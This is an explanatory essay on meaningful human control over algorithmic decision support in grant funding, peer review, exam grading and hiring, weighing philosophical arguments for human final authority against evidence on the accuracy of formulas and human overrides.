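# Meaningful human control over algorithmic decisions in institutional evaluation

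## Evaluation by institutions, the algorithms used in it, and the idea of human control

In institutional evaluation, an organisation judges people or their work against criteria it sets, to allocate a place, a post, a grade, a grant or a publication. Universities do this when they admit students and grade examinations, employers when they hire, research funders when they choose among proposals, and journals and academic conferences when they decide which papers to accept. Funders, journals and conferences rely heavily on peer review, in which researchers from the same field assess the work. An examiner can in principle give every candidate a high grade, but admissions offices, employers and funders have a fixed number of places or a fixed budget, so one applicant's result depends on who else applied.

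Many of these organisations now use software to help them evaluate. A decision support system is software that gives a score, ranking, summary or recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision. Organisations usually want one because of the volume of work they have to evaluate. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues report that researchers accepted 43.6% of invitations to review at five Elsevier journals in 2010 and 30.9% in 2017, while the number of submissions kept growing.

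### The stages of a selection

A full selection process has roughly eight stages: setting criteria, intake, screening, scoring, expert review, deliberation, decision and appeal. Real processes merge or skip some of these (an examination board has nobody to screen out, and a small employer may score, deliberate and decide in one meeting). The biomedical grant programme of the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, has unusually good public documentation. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes it from the inside. The programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funded 6.7% of those in its 2023 edition.

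The organisation decides what it is looking for before any application arrives. "La Caixa" asks its reviewers to judge a project's quality, methodology and potential impact, and the team's capacities. Algorithms play a small part at this stage. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook that grew out of work with 13 research funders, describes how a funder can map research publications by topic, find subjects missing from its own portfolio and aim future calls at them.

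At intake, staff or software check that an application is complete and eligible. Journals have automated much of this. The publisher Frontiers has a tool that helps editors assess language quality, check figures, and detect plagiarism and conflicts of interest. Another product, Editorial Manager, offers a check of "research quality", but Carbonell Cortés and colleagues point out that in practice this means checking for things like a funding statement or a note on where the data are.

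Screening goes further than eligibility because it concerns merit. In pre-screening, an algorithm can remove or flag candidates before anyone has assessed them in full. An employer might filter CVs this way, and a journal might use a model's prediction of poor reviews to decide whether to send a manuscript to reviewers. Scoring gives each remaining candidate a number. Reviewers at "la Caixa" score from 1 to 8, and several research teams have built algorithms intended to reproduce reviewers' scores from the text alone.

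Expert review takes most of the labour. Around 200 people review remotely for the "la Caixa" Foundation, and under its 2026 guidelines each starts with between 5 and 15 proposals. The most common use of algorithms at this stage is to assign reviewers. Funders in China, Russia, Canada and Norway all use software to match proposals with reviewers, and large machine-learning conferences have done the same with papers. Other tools check the work itself, such as Statcheck, which looks for errors in reported statistics. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can draft a whole review or comment on one that a person has written. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an experiment at the International Conference on Learning Representations, which offered reviewers machine feedback on a random selection of their reviews. Raters who did not know which version was which judged the revised reviews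 to be better.

After remote scoring at "la Caixa", about 80 proposals go forward to panel interviews, 12 to 17 in each subject area. In the 2020 edition, a proposal's rank moved by an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the remote scores and the interviews, a large change for such a short list. Algorithms can support deliberation at this stage by compiling the reviewers' comments, or by showing which reviewers mark harshly and where they disagree.

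The decision belongs to whoever has final authority, meaning the recognised power to make the decision that takes effect and to reject any recommendation. Software can be set up to act without such a person. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in decision making* (2021), a discussion document from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, gives the example of a system that rejects a manuscript for plagiarism based on a text-overlap score that nobody checks.

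The last stage is appeal, where it exists. COPE holds that authors may challenge a decision made by AI through the same procedure as any other. The "La Caixa" foundation gave applicants no way to contest either a peer review or an eligibility check, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argue that applicants removed with an algorithm's help should have one. Algorithms contribute to appeals mostly through the records they leave. The foundation logs which proposals its system flags, and has built charts that show how each section of a proposal affected the prediction.

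Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, separates four activities that these stages mix together: prediction (what is likely to happen), evaluation (how something performs against a criterion), organisational judgement (which grounds matter and what to conclude from them) and authorisation (whether those grounds are enough to commit the organisation). A funder can hand evaluation to a machine and keep authorisation for a committee. But Hill notes that thresholds, such as a score below which a case never reaches a person, can change who decides in practice even when the formal rules stay the same.

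### A funder with 400 proposals

Suppose a research funder receives 400 proposals and has money for 10 grants. An algorithm processes all 400 and shortlists 20. A panel of experts reads the 20, discusses them and awards the 10 grants. The panel has final authority, since it can turn down any proposal on the shortlist and must approve every grant, but it does not see the other 380 proposals.

The panel funds half of the applications it reads. An applicant has on average a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the panel and a 1 in 40 chance of a grant. Of the 390 applicants who get nothing, 380 are rejected at the shortlist stage and 10 by the panel.

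This imaginary funder relies on its algorithm far more than "la Caixa" does. In the Spanish foundation's 2023 call, the system flagged 98 of 493 proposals as unlikely to succeed. Two experienced reviewers checked each flagged proposal, and a reasonable doubt from either was enough to keep it in. They restored 35 and confirmed the removal of 63, so 430 proposals went on to ordinary peer review. People therefore checked every proposal the "la Caixa" algorithm picked out for removal, whereas the imaginary funder's algorithm selects the strongest proposals and nobody checks the rest. The four national funders mentioned above are even more cautious, since the systems that Carbonell Cortés and colleagues describe there only find and assign reviewers.

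### Fixed rules, trained models and language models

Quite different kinds of software could produce that shortlist of 20. All of them involve judgements about what makes a proposal good, but where those judgements are made differs from one kind to another.

With a fixed rule, somebody writes down in advance exactly what the software will do. The funder might give points for publications, previous grants and a partner in industry, add them up and keep the 20 highest totals. COPE calls this automation and distinguishes it from AI. Choosing what earns points, how many, and where to set the cutoff involves value judgements. Anyone with access to the rule can see these judgements, but they are easy to mistake for administrative details. For example, a citation count can seem neutral even though researchers can cite themselves.

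A model trained on past decisions has no list of criteria. "La Caixa" sorted the full texts of proposals from earlier calls into three classes by peer-review score, then trained three separate models to predict the class of a new proposal. For the 2023 call, the bottom class covered scores below 5.54 and the top class scores above 6.19. When reviewers asked what criteria the system used, the foundation replied that the system had none and relied only on statistical similarity to earlier proposals. It therefore rates a proposal highly if it resembles those that past reviewers rewarded, even if they rewarded them for bad reasons. Newman-Griffis and colleagues warn that models trained on a funder's history will probably work poorly for radically new ideas or unusual combinations of disciplines.

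People make further value judgements when they set up such a model. In a trial on the 546 eligible proposals of the 2022 call, all three "la Caixa" models flagged 116 proposals for removal, at least two flagged 160, and at least one flagged 216. The foundation chose to require all three to agree. It could not derive that choice from statistics, because the choice depends on how much reviewing time the funder is willing to spend to avoid removing a good proposal.

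The values built into a large language model that writes reviews are harder to identify. Its developers first train it to predict text and then, usually, adjust it towards answers that human raters prefer. The funder would give it each proposal with a written instruction, get back a page of strengths and weaknesses with a rating, and rank the proposals by rating. The model's values come from the text it learned from, the human raters' preferences and the wording of the instruction. The page does not show all of these values, although it reads like a set of reasons. Porsdam Mann and colleagues discuss research that traced the sudden popularity of words such as "delve" in scientific abstracts to training on human preferences, and they suggest that the same training might lead models to favour conventional ideas. The evidence is about vocabulary, so extending it to ideas is a guess, though a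 reasonable one. They also think that different training could counteract the effect. They describe OpenReviewer, a system trained on 79,000 expert reviews for machine-learning conferences. Its recommendations matched those of human reviewers more than twice as often as those of GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, and it was less inclined to praise. It presumably also learned the preferences of machine-learning reviewers.

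A language model can also be a model trained on past decisions, as OpenReviewer shows, and the labels given to these systems are not always reliable. Science|Business, a research policy news outlet, described the "la Caixa" system as generative AI. Its three models are language models of a sort, but they only assign a proposal to a class and do not generate text.

### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

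Organisations that use such tools often promise a human in the loop, meaning a person acts somewhere between the algorithm's output and its effect. The term does not imply that this person can change the result. The panel that reads 20 proposals and picks 10 is in the loop, and so is a clerk who signs every list the software produces.

The more demanding phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In March 2013 a British minister told parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". The following month Article 36, a British campaign group, replied that the government needed to explain what this meant. A 2011 Ministry of Defence paper had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors was only a small technical step and could be legal. Even a fully autonomous weapon could be said to be under human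 control, since a person sets the parameters of its mission. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) therefore called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information, including why the system has suggested a particular target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

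Article 36 (2016) later reduced the idea to two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt, without clear awareness of what is happening, is not really in control. Critics complained that "meaningful" was vague. The group answered that the word marked a threshold that states still had to define, and that "appropriate" or "effective" would have been just as vague.

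The phrase also became less precise as it spread. UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which made it unclear what the human was supposed to control. The same question arises for the funder, whose panel controls 10 awards but does not clearly control what happens to 400 proposals.

Philosophers then tried to define the threshold. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) lists several ways a person can be present without being in control. The person may influence only a less morally important part of the process, or may have too little information or too few options. Even someone whose action makes a real difference may be unable to respond properly in the circumstances, or may misunderstand what the system can do. The paper sets two conditions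 for control, "tracking" (the system responds to the relevant human reasons) and "tracing" (the outcome leads back to a person who understands the system and their own responsibility).

Publishing took up the subject soon afterwards. At a forum in November 2019, COPE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in decision making* (2019) asked members whether fully automating some editorial processes would be unethical. The 2021 discussion document recommended that an editor be directly involved in any final decision to accept or reject, but it used the term "human oversight" rather than "meaningful human control", the phrase from the weapons debate. That phrase was used at the webinar where COPE launched the document. The speakers included Ibo van de Poel, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology, where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also worked (COPE, 2021).

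Van de Poel's slides for that talk, *Using AI for decision support*, apply meaningful human control to editorial decisions and name tracking and tracing as its conditions. On this view, a human in the loop may not be enough if the editor lacks the time, information or ability to decide. Involving many people can also be a problem, since it may be unclear who is responsible for the result. Meaningful control does not require a person to take part in every decision. It might be enough for someone to supervise the system from outside, or to have made the important choices when designing it, provided that humans make the core decisions in a meaningful way.

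The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes humans ultimately responsible for the accuracy of anything produced with AI. ICMJE also asks authors, editors and reviewers to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. The guidance does not specify how much of a manuscript an editor must read before acting on a tool's output.

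## Reasons for leaving the final decision to people

COPE recommends that an editor take a direct part in any final decision on a manuscript, and ICMJE holds people responsible for whatever they produce with AI. Such rules rest on a belief that something goes wrong when a machine makes the final decision. Philosophers and lawyers have defended that belief on at least five grounds: respect for the person judged, that person's autonomy, the legitimacy of the institution, the role of peers in setting standards, and the idea that praise and blame need a human author.

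None of these arguments depends on people judging more accurately than machines, which is a separate and mostly empirical question. The law professor Aziz Huq makes the fullest case against these arguments in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He writes about state decisions such as bail and welfare, but most of his reasoning also applies to grants and degrees.

### Respect for the person judged

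Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that people lose something when an AI system makes a grave decision about them, even if human experts would have reached the same conclusion. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person whose life a decision will change deserves "recognition respect". The philosopher Stephen Darwall used this term for the respect people can claim simply because they are moral agents, whatever their merits.
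2. To show that respect, somebody has to grasp what the decision means for this particular life and endorse the judgement as their own. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. An AI system cannot do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. A person who merely reports the system's output does not do it either.
4. So in at least some high-stakes cases, a human being should make the decision.

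The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which rules out the arrangement many institutions would try first, in which a machine recommends and a person may override it. Susienka expects that people would seldom override the machine, given the pressure to conform, and she quotes a warning from the legal scholar Karen Yeung that they may become "moral crumple zones", people whose main function is to absorb blame. The third premise is open to dispute, but Susienka also argues that even a machine that could bear the weight would lack the obligations that a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient.

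Huq disputes the assumption that a human decision-maker shows more respect than a machine. A person may have their flaws aired in front of a powerful stranger who ranks them in a few minutes and may simply dislike them. An impersonal machine could be less humiliating. He also suspects that people want a human judge out of habit, and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary.

Susienka describes the human decisions people ought to get, but an institution choosing a procedure has to consider the ones they often get, which Huq describes. A reviewer who skims a proposal late at night is not bearing anyone's moral weight, so the argument from respect favours a human decision only if the institution also gives reviewers enough time to make it properly.

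There is also a problem of scope. Susienka's main examples are judges, doctors and citizens, who already have duties to the people affected. A university that expels a student or an employer that dismisses someone fits this pattern fairly well. A grant reviewer usually has no relationship with the applicant. Susienka thinks the decisions most in need of protection probably concern liberty, health and relationships, and she would leave the exact boundary to public deliberation. She also accepts that a person with experience of biased treatment might prefer an AI judge. (She lists Huq among the supporters of a right to a human decision, which is odd, since his article argues against one.)

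### Standards that people can understand and act on

The school district in Houston, Texas, used EVAAS, a proprietary statistical model, to decide which teachers to dismiss. EVAAS is a "value-added" model, which tries to estimate how much a teacher contributes to students' progress in tests. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), report that the district had no mechanism to guard against basic clerical and coding errors. It also refused to correct errors, on the grounds that it would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and change every other teacher's report. The court that heard the teachers' complaint described the system's "house-of-cards fragility".

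One argument starts from the premise that people are autonomous, meaning that they form their own view of what matters and try to live by it. Its second premise is that respecting autonomy means treating people only in ways allowed by principles that everyone affected could reasonably endorse. Teachers could endorse being evaluated, and even the dismissal of colleagues who really are ineffective. Whether they could endorse a particular system depends on how reliable it is, whether it measures things they are responsible for, how much is at stake, and whether it burdens some groups more than others. The conclusion is that a district wrongs its teachers if it dismisses them using a system that does badly on these counts.

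Value-added models do quite badly at separating a teacher's performance from factors outside her control. Rubel and colleagues quote the American Statistical Association's finding that teachers account for about 1% to 14% of the variability in test scores. They imagine two teachers with equally poor results, one of whom set unsuitable work while the other taught in a room without air conditioning. Only the first is responsible for her score. In Tennessee, two teachers with excellent classroom observations received middling evaluations because their ratings included a score for the whole school, which was used because the state's model did not cover their subjects. One lost a bonus and the other could not be considered for tenure. In Ohio, an analysis of EVAAS, a value-added model, found that average scores were two and a half times higher in districts with a median family income above $35,000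 than in poorer ones.

The stakes matter a great deal. Teachers might not object if a school shared the same unreliable scores privately with each of them, as information about their own practice.

Rubel and colleagues also argue that people need to know enough about a system to correct its mistakes or soften their effects (practical agency), and to make sense of what has happened to them even when they can do nothing about it (cognitive agency). One of their examples is Carmen Arroyo, who could not move her son into her apartment after an automated background check. The company behind the check did not give the apartment complex the details of the supposed offence, so she had nothing specific to contest.

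The strongest objection is that none of this requires a human decision. A head teacher who dismisses people on a hunch fails the test of reasonable endorsement, while an accurate, well-explained model could pass it. This would not trouble Rubel and colleagues, who say many of their arguments apply to a wide range of social and technical systems. They argue that people have a claim to information and to the correction of false data. Somebody must have the power to make the correction, so the argument supports human review of contested results, at least until institutions trust machines to do that review.

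Corrections are awkward in competitive evaluation, as Houston's excuse shows. If the funder with 10 grants discovers after making the awards that its software misread a rejected proposal, it must find money for an eleventh grant or take one away from another recipient. This difficulty is a reason to let applicants challenge the shortlist before the panel meets, but it hardly justifies leaving known errors in place.

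### Institutions that can justify their criteria

The argument from legitimacy concerns the institution more than the individual. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, starts from the premise that anyone who makes decisions about people exercises power over them and, when the stakes are high, owes them a justification for how that power is used. An institution cannot justify arbitrary decisions, so the chapter concludes that it should not use a decision system, automated or otherwise, whose criteria it cannot defend.

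The chapter takes two senses of "arbitrary" from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. A decision can be arbitrary because the institution applies its rules inconsistently, so similar applicants get different results. It can also be arbitrary because the rule has no good reason behind it. A coach who picks a running team by the colour of the runners' shoes is arbitrary in the second sense, however consistently he does it. Software is good at preventing inconsistency, but it can apply a bad rule to everyone.

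England's school grading in 2020 is a harder case, because the rule had reasons behind it. The pandemic had forced the government to cancel the exams. Ofqual, the examinations regulator, asked schools to submit a grade for each student in each subject and to rank the students. Except for small groups, Ofqual then set the teachers' grades aside. It used a model to calculate the spread of grades each school should receive, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. It assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

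When the A-level results, which English universities use to decide admission, came out that August, the model had lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' grades. A strong student at a school with weak past results could miss a top grade because the model allocated few or none to that school. Students protested that Ofqual was grading them on the performance of earlier students. Within days the government gave in and let students have their teachers' grade wherever it was higher.

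Ofqual could justify its model nationally. Teachers' grades were generous overall, and the regulator wanted a grade from 2020 to mean the same as one from 2019. It was right to worry, because the share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to about 38% once the teachers' grades counted. But a grade also has to be justified to the student who receives it, and "your school does not usually get this grade" is a poor answer to someone who asks what was wrong with their work.

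An example that Huq adapts from the philosopher Martin Smith helps to explain why this is a poor answer. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend in the room believes it because she can see it. If the screen had been another colour, only the friend's belief would have changed. Huq says that general evidence like the owner's is fine for predictions, but he allows that it may not be enough for assigning responsibility for a past action, where deterrence and perhaps blame are involved. A grade is meant to record what a student has already achieved, although it does not assign blame. Huq uses his distinction to defend most machine decisions, but it counts against the 2020 grades, because the number of top grades at a school would have been much the same whatever that year's students had written.

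The legitimacy argument requires people to choose criteria they can defend to those they judge, but it does not imply that a person should have decided each grade. People had written the rule and ranked the students. An official applying the same formula by hand would have produced the same results and deserved the same complaint.

Nobody can foresee every relevant fact, which gives some support to human review. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an automated system that assessed whether ill people should have a state-funded carer. In the field for foot problems, an assessor recorded that one person had none, because that person was an amputee. A human reviewer who knew the purpose of the question would have seen at once that the answer was absurd.

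### Whether committees meet the same standard

The main objection to the legitimacy argument is that it faults algorithms for being opaque when committees are not transparent either. A committee's members may have different reasons for the same vote, may not know what really moved them, and may agree on an explanation only after deciding. Huq argues that machine-learning tools may be roughly as opaque as human decisions, and that criminal courts are also opaque to a bewildered defendant. He adds that states often act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court turns down most appeals without explanation, and trial judges rule on objections in a word. If every official act needed a full justification, government could not function.

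*When is automated decision making legitimate?* rejects the comparison between machines and individual human minds. In hiring, credit and admissions, machines usually replace a bureaucracy that has written rules, set roles and a procedure for complaints, rather than one person's private judgement. Institutions built those protections because human minds are inscrutable and prone to error. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, whom the chapter quotes, similarly argues that institutions require decision-makers to give reasons without expecting an accurate report of anyone's thoughts.

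This is a good answer where the protections exist. A stated reason gives an applicant something to contest and commits the institution to treating similar cases the same way in future, even if it leaves out much of the discussion behind the decision. But many funders and employers send rejected applicants only a standard letter. These institutions cannot object to an algorithm on the grounds that it gives no reasons. An algorithm may even be easier to examine in one respect, since an auditor can change a single detail of an application and run the model again, which is impossible with a past panel. The double-standard objection therefore works against institutions that already explain their decisions badly, and the sensible response is to demand better explanations from both people and algorithms.

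Huq's second reply is that machine decisions do have reasons, which people supplied earlier when they chose the training data, the features and the goal. This is convincing for a fixed rule, but less so for a model like the one at "la Caixa", which has no list of criteria and only learned to imitate reviewers' scores. The foundation could explain why it built the model, but that is not a reason for flagging one proposal rather than another.

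### Judgement by peers

The fourth argument rests on peer review having a purpose beyond sorting applications. In *Fair or Flawed?*, Sikimić (2025) starts from the premise that evaluating science requires experts to keep updating their knowledge and their research values, meaning their views about what kinds of research are worth doing. She also holds that diversity, exploration and intellectual inclusion matter to science, and that full automation could lead funders to disregard them. She concludes that funders may add AI to the standard review process but should not automate it completely, and that reviewers should be able to override the AI's suggestions.

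The first premise matches how standards tend to develop. A panel may not know what it thinks about a new method until a proposal forces it to decide, and the argument that follows can change what its members look for next year. A model trained on earlier decisions has the standards of those years built in. Susienka makes a similar point about courts. She argues that judges who apply a law to actual people repeatedly face the question of whether it is a good law, and she fears that people who stop making such judgements will lose both the skill and the sense that the rules are theirs to change.

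Some people argue more bluntly that an AI system is not a peer. This argument is better made in terms of membership than knowledge, because a model may know the literature of a field better than any member of the panel. A peer works under the same standards that she applies to others. Unlike a language model, she may have a proposal of her own at risk next year. Colleagues can also ask her to defend her judgement and hold it against her if she can't.

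Established researchers can, however, be hostile to their peers' unfamiliar ideas and use their power over grants to protect their own approach. Most researchers now decline journals' invitations to review, which makes it harder to describe reviewing as the work of the whole community. The argument for judgment by peers also has little force outside research, since examiners are not students' peers and recruiters are not usually applicants' peers.

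Huq offers a more general objection. He agrees that human decisions can keep criteria open and let rules develop from case to case, whereas the kind of machine learning he discusses needs a fully specified goal. But he says an institution can make room for revision elsewhere. A funder could let software score every proposal and hold a yearly meeting at which researchers revise the criteria. This would meet part of Sikimić's concern, but the researchers would be revising the criteria without having read the proposals those criteria had rejected. To find out what they were missing, they would need to read a fair sample of the rejected proposals, including some that the software ranked near the bottom, though this would still be far less work than reading every proposal.

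### Whether praise and blame need a human author

The fifth argument comes from criminal justice. *Justice by Algorithm* uses two imaginary judges to examine whether anything is lost when a judge defers to an algorithm. Judge Judy weighs each case and chooses the sentence herself. Judge Joe always follows the recommendation of a program called ProTRACTOR, which is exactly as good at sentencing as Judy.

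The article argues that condemnation is lost when a judge such as Joe relies on the program ProTRACTOR to decide sentences. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that punishment expresses disapproval, while mere penalties such as parking fines do not. The article's first premise is that sentencing also expresses this disapproval, and that this is valuable, partly because it shows victims that their community takes their rights seriously. The second premise is that nobody can condemn through a decision that is not really theirs. Joe is responsible for choosing to rely on ProTRACTOR, but the individual sentences do not reflect his values. For example, if the program had a hidden racial bias, his sentences would be biased even if he was not.

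*Justice by Algorithm* concludes that the people who design the algorithm, rather than the judge, could do the condemning, provided they understand and control what it does and have the standing to act for the political community. The article calls this "meaningful public control". A private company could do the work under strict public specifications, but not according to its own preferences. Machine-learning systems pose a difficulty because no human writes the rules they end up using.

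According to the article, a court tells people how wrong a crime was partly through the severity of the sentence. If a program set the length of the sentence and the judge explained in her own words why the crime was wrong, her explanation would have no connection to the number of years. This weighs against the objection that the community could express its disapproval in some other way. Feinberg's critics have made the same objection about punishment, arguing that a public statement could condemn a crime without locking anybody up.

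Most selection is very different from punishment. The funder condemns nobody when it turns down 390 proposals, because it has only 10 grants and many of the rejected proposals may be excellent. There is also no victim who needs to see the community take a stand against a wrong. An eligibility check expresses even less condemnation and is more like Feinberg's parking fine.

Findings of misconduct are the exception, and the argument from sentencing applies to them almost unchanged. A journal that rejects a manuscript for plagiarism is accusing its author of something shameful. In COPE's example, the system rejects the manuscript based on a text-overlap score that nobody has checked. An editor who has not looked at the overlapping passages is in the same position as Joe.

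The solution proposed for sentencing may not be enough for praise. A prize or a distinction is supposed to express admiration, and it would seem hollow if none of the people giving it had admired the work. A legislature can decide in advance how bad burglary is, so the designers of an algorithm can express society's view of burglaries that have not happened yet, but nobody can decide in advance what will be admirable about an original piece of research. Somebody probably has to read it. This applies to a grant only so far as it is an honour, and most applicants would happily accept the money from a committee that thought of it purely as an investment.

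### The alternative of a well-calibrated machine

Huq proposes a different right, to a well-calibrated machine decision, rather than asking people to accept whatever a machine decides. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the normal performance standards of its industry. It should also be consistent with due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work.

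He begins his argument by asking what a human decision could mean. People choose every algorithm's data and goals and adjust it over time, so a right to some human involvement would be empty. To have any content, it must be a right to human judgement after the machine has classified a particular person.

The case Huq takes most seriously is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. A conscientious official investigated and found the error. Huq nonetheless opposes giving everyone access to such an official, for several reasons. Reviewers introduce errors of their own, and he cites evidence from criminal justice that human overrides tend to make predictions worse. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between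 judges grew sharply. The people who appeal will often be those with money and education rather than those with the best case, and the reviewer cannot easily tell honest applicants from cunning ones. If the law lists the only facts that count, any new facts an applicant raises will not matter. And if the system is missing something important, it is better to fix it for everyone than to help only the few who complain.

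He also considers a narrower right, under which only people who fall just on the wrong side of a threshold could appeal. For the funder, this might mean reviewing the proposals ranked 21 to 40. He is sceptical even of this, because a wrong reversal gives an undeserving applicant a benefit that is then unavailable to a needier one. This objection is stronger for grants than for many other decisions, since every proposal that an appeal panel wrongly restores takes time or money from a better one.

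Still, an institution has to know that its system is faulty before it can repair it, and complaints are one way it finds out. Houston's teachers exposed the weaknesses of EVAAS by contesting their scores. Rubel and colleagues report that one of the companies that spread the false information about Taylor had a policy of not changing its records when someone pointed out an inaccuracy. Huq accepts that individual reviews, alongside audits, may help to diagnose wider problems, so his disagreement with the supporters of appeals is largely about how many reviews to hold and who should be able to demand one.

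Calibration also requires an outcome to check predictions against. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, but there is no similar test for whether a proposal deserved a grant. The "la Caixa" models predicted peer-review scores, so even a perfectly calibrated version would predict only how past reviewers would have scored a proposal. Huq says institutions should not use machines where there is no workable quantity to predict, and he gives job performance as a possible example. He also excludes decisions with an ethical or otherwise normative element, which would include choosing which research deserves support.

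The second limit has weakened more than the first since Huq wrote in 2020 about tools that classify and predict. Language models can now discuss a proposal's merits against criteria as loose as "importance". This makes them more useful to a funder, but it does not provide the missing test, because their developers can still check such assessments only against what people think. Huq's proposal is most persuasive for tasks with an agreed right answer, such as marking routine exam questions.

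### What each argument supports

Huq is right that the timing of human involvement matters. People can write the criteria before any application arrives, decide each case, or review contested results. The five arguments support these roles to different degrees.

| Argument | A human decision in every case | Human authorship of the criteria | Human review on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | Yes, where the stakes are grave and the decision-maker already has duties to the person | Not sufficient | Not sufficient, since it reaches only those who appeal |
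| Autonomy | No | Not strictly, but the criteria must be reliable, explained and fair to those judged | Yes, to correct errors |
| Legitimacy | No | Yes | Yes, for facts the criteria did not foresee |
| Peer judgement | No, but peers must read enough cases to keep revising their standards | Yes | Partly: reviewers need the power to override, whether or not anyone appeals |
| Expression | For prizes and findings of misconduct, but not for ordinary selection | Enough for condemnation in sentencing, if the authors act for the public | Not sufficient, since an unchecked accusation has already done its harm |

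Only the argument from respect supports a human decision across a class of ordinary cases, and grant-making is among the cases it fits least well. The funder's 380 unread applicants therefore have a weak claim that a person should have read their proposals. They have a much stronger claim to know what criteria the algorithm used, to have researchers vouch for those criteria, and to get a mistake corrected before the money is gone. The funder, as described so far, does not offer them any of these.

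## Whether human authority makes evaluations less accurate

Many applicants would prefer a more accurate decision to a human one. If an algorithm judges better than people, a person who overrules it will usually make the result worse, and somebody will lose a place or a grant they should have had. Suppose the funder's panel passes over the proposal that the algorithm ranked 5th and funds the one it ranked 15th. If the algorithm was right, the applicant whose proposal ranked 5th has lost a grant because a person had the final say.

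Someone who is less accurate than a machine on average can still improve its decisions if she overrules it only when she has information it lacks. A panel member might know, for example, that another laboratory has just tried a proposal's main experiment and failed. Researchers therefore have to examine the decisions that people change, as well as compare people with machines overall.

### Formulas and hiring tests

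Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1950s. In 1971, Robyn Dawes published a study of graduate admissions in his own psychology department at the University of Oregon. His 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, discusses that study alongside similar research on other kinds of expert.

The study covered 111 students whom the department had admitted between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 the faculty rated them from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding), and Dawes checked how well the information available at admission predicted those ratings. A formula that combined a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for the admissions committee's own scores was 0.19. Squaring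 these correlations shows that the formula accounted for about 14% of the variation in the ratings and the committee's scores for about 4%. A dean who heard the results dismissed the improvement because both correlations were so low.

The formula did not need carefully chosen weights. When Dawes counted the three pieces of information equally, the correlation rose to 0.48. He argued that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. He cited a study of doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. The doctors' overall severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did.

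The admissions study has obvious weaknesses. The committee had changed its scoring scale over the years, so Dawes could test it on only 23 of the 111 students. All 111 had been admitted, so the study could not show how well the committee distinguished them from the people it turned away. But many other studies had similar results, and Dawes found none in which experts beat a formula when both used the same information. This finding does not cover cases in which the expert has information that the formula lacks.

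Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because the firms spent weeks training recruits and half of them left within 99 days. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. People hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer.

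Hoffman and colleagues counted a manager as overruling the test, or making an exception, whenever the manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over anyone with a better colour. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions open to them. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they had better information, those who made more of them should have hired better recruits.

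Some applicants whom a manager had passed over got a job at the same place a few months later, which allowed a more direct comparison with the people hired ahead of them. When a manager had hired a red applicant first, the greens and yellows hired later stayed about 14% and 12% longer than the red. Greens also seemed to stay 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on. There was no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity, since recruits of managers who made more exceptions did not produce more per hour.

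This is good evidence, but not from an experiment. The data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been green applicants who turned down an offer. The pattern held when Hoffman and colleagues controlled for local labour markets and the mix of applicants. They also warn against applying the result to skilled work, citing Li and Agha's earlier finding that reviewers' scores for scientific proposals contain information about quality that isn't in CVs or other metrics. A call centre would probably do well to limit its managers' exceptions, but a research funder can't draw the same conclusion from this study.

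### People and machines together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI improved results where people alone had outperformed it, but adding people worsened results where the AI alone had outperformed them.

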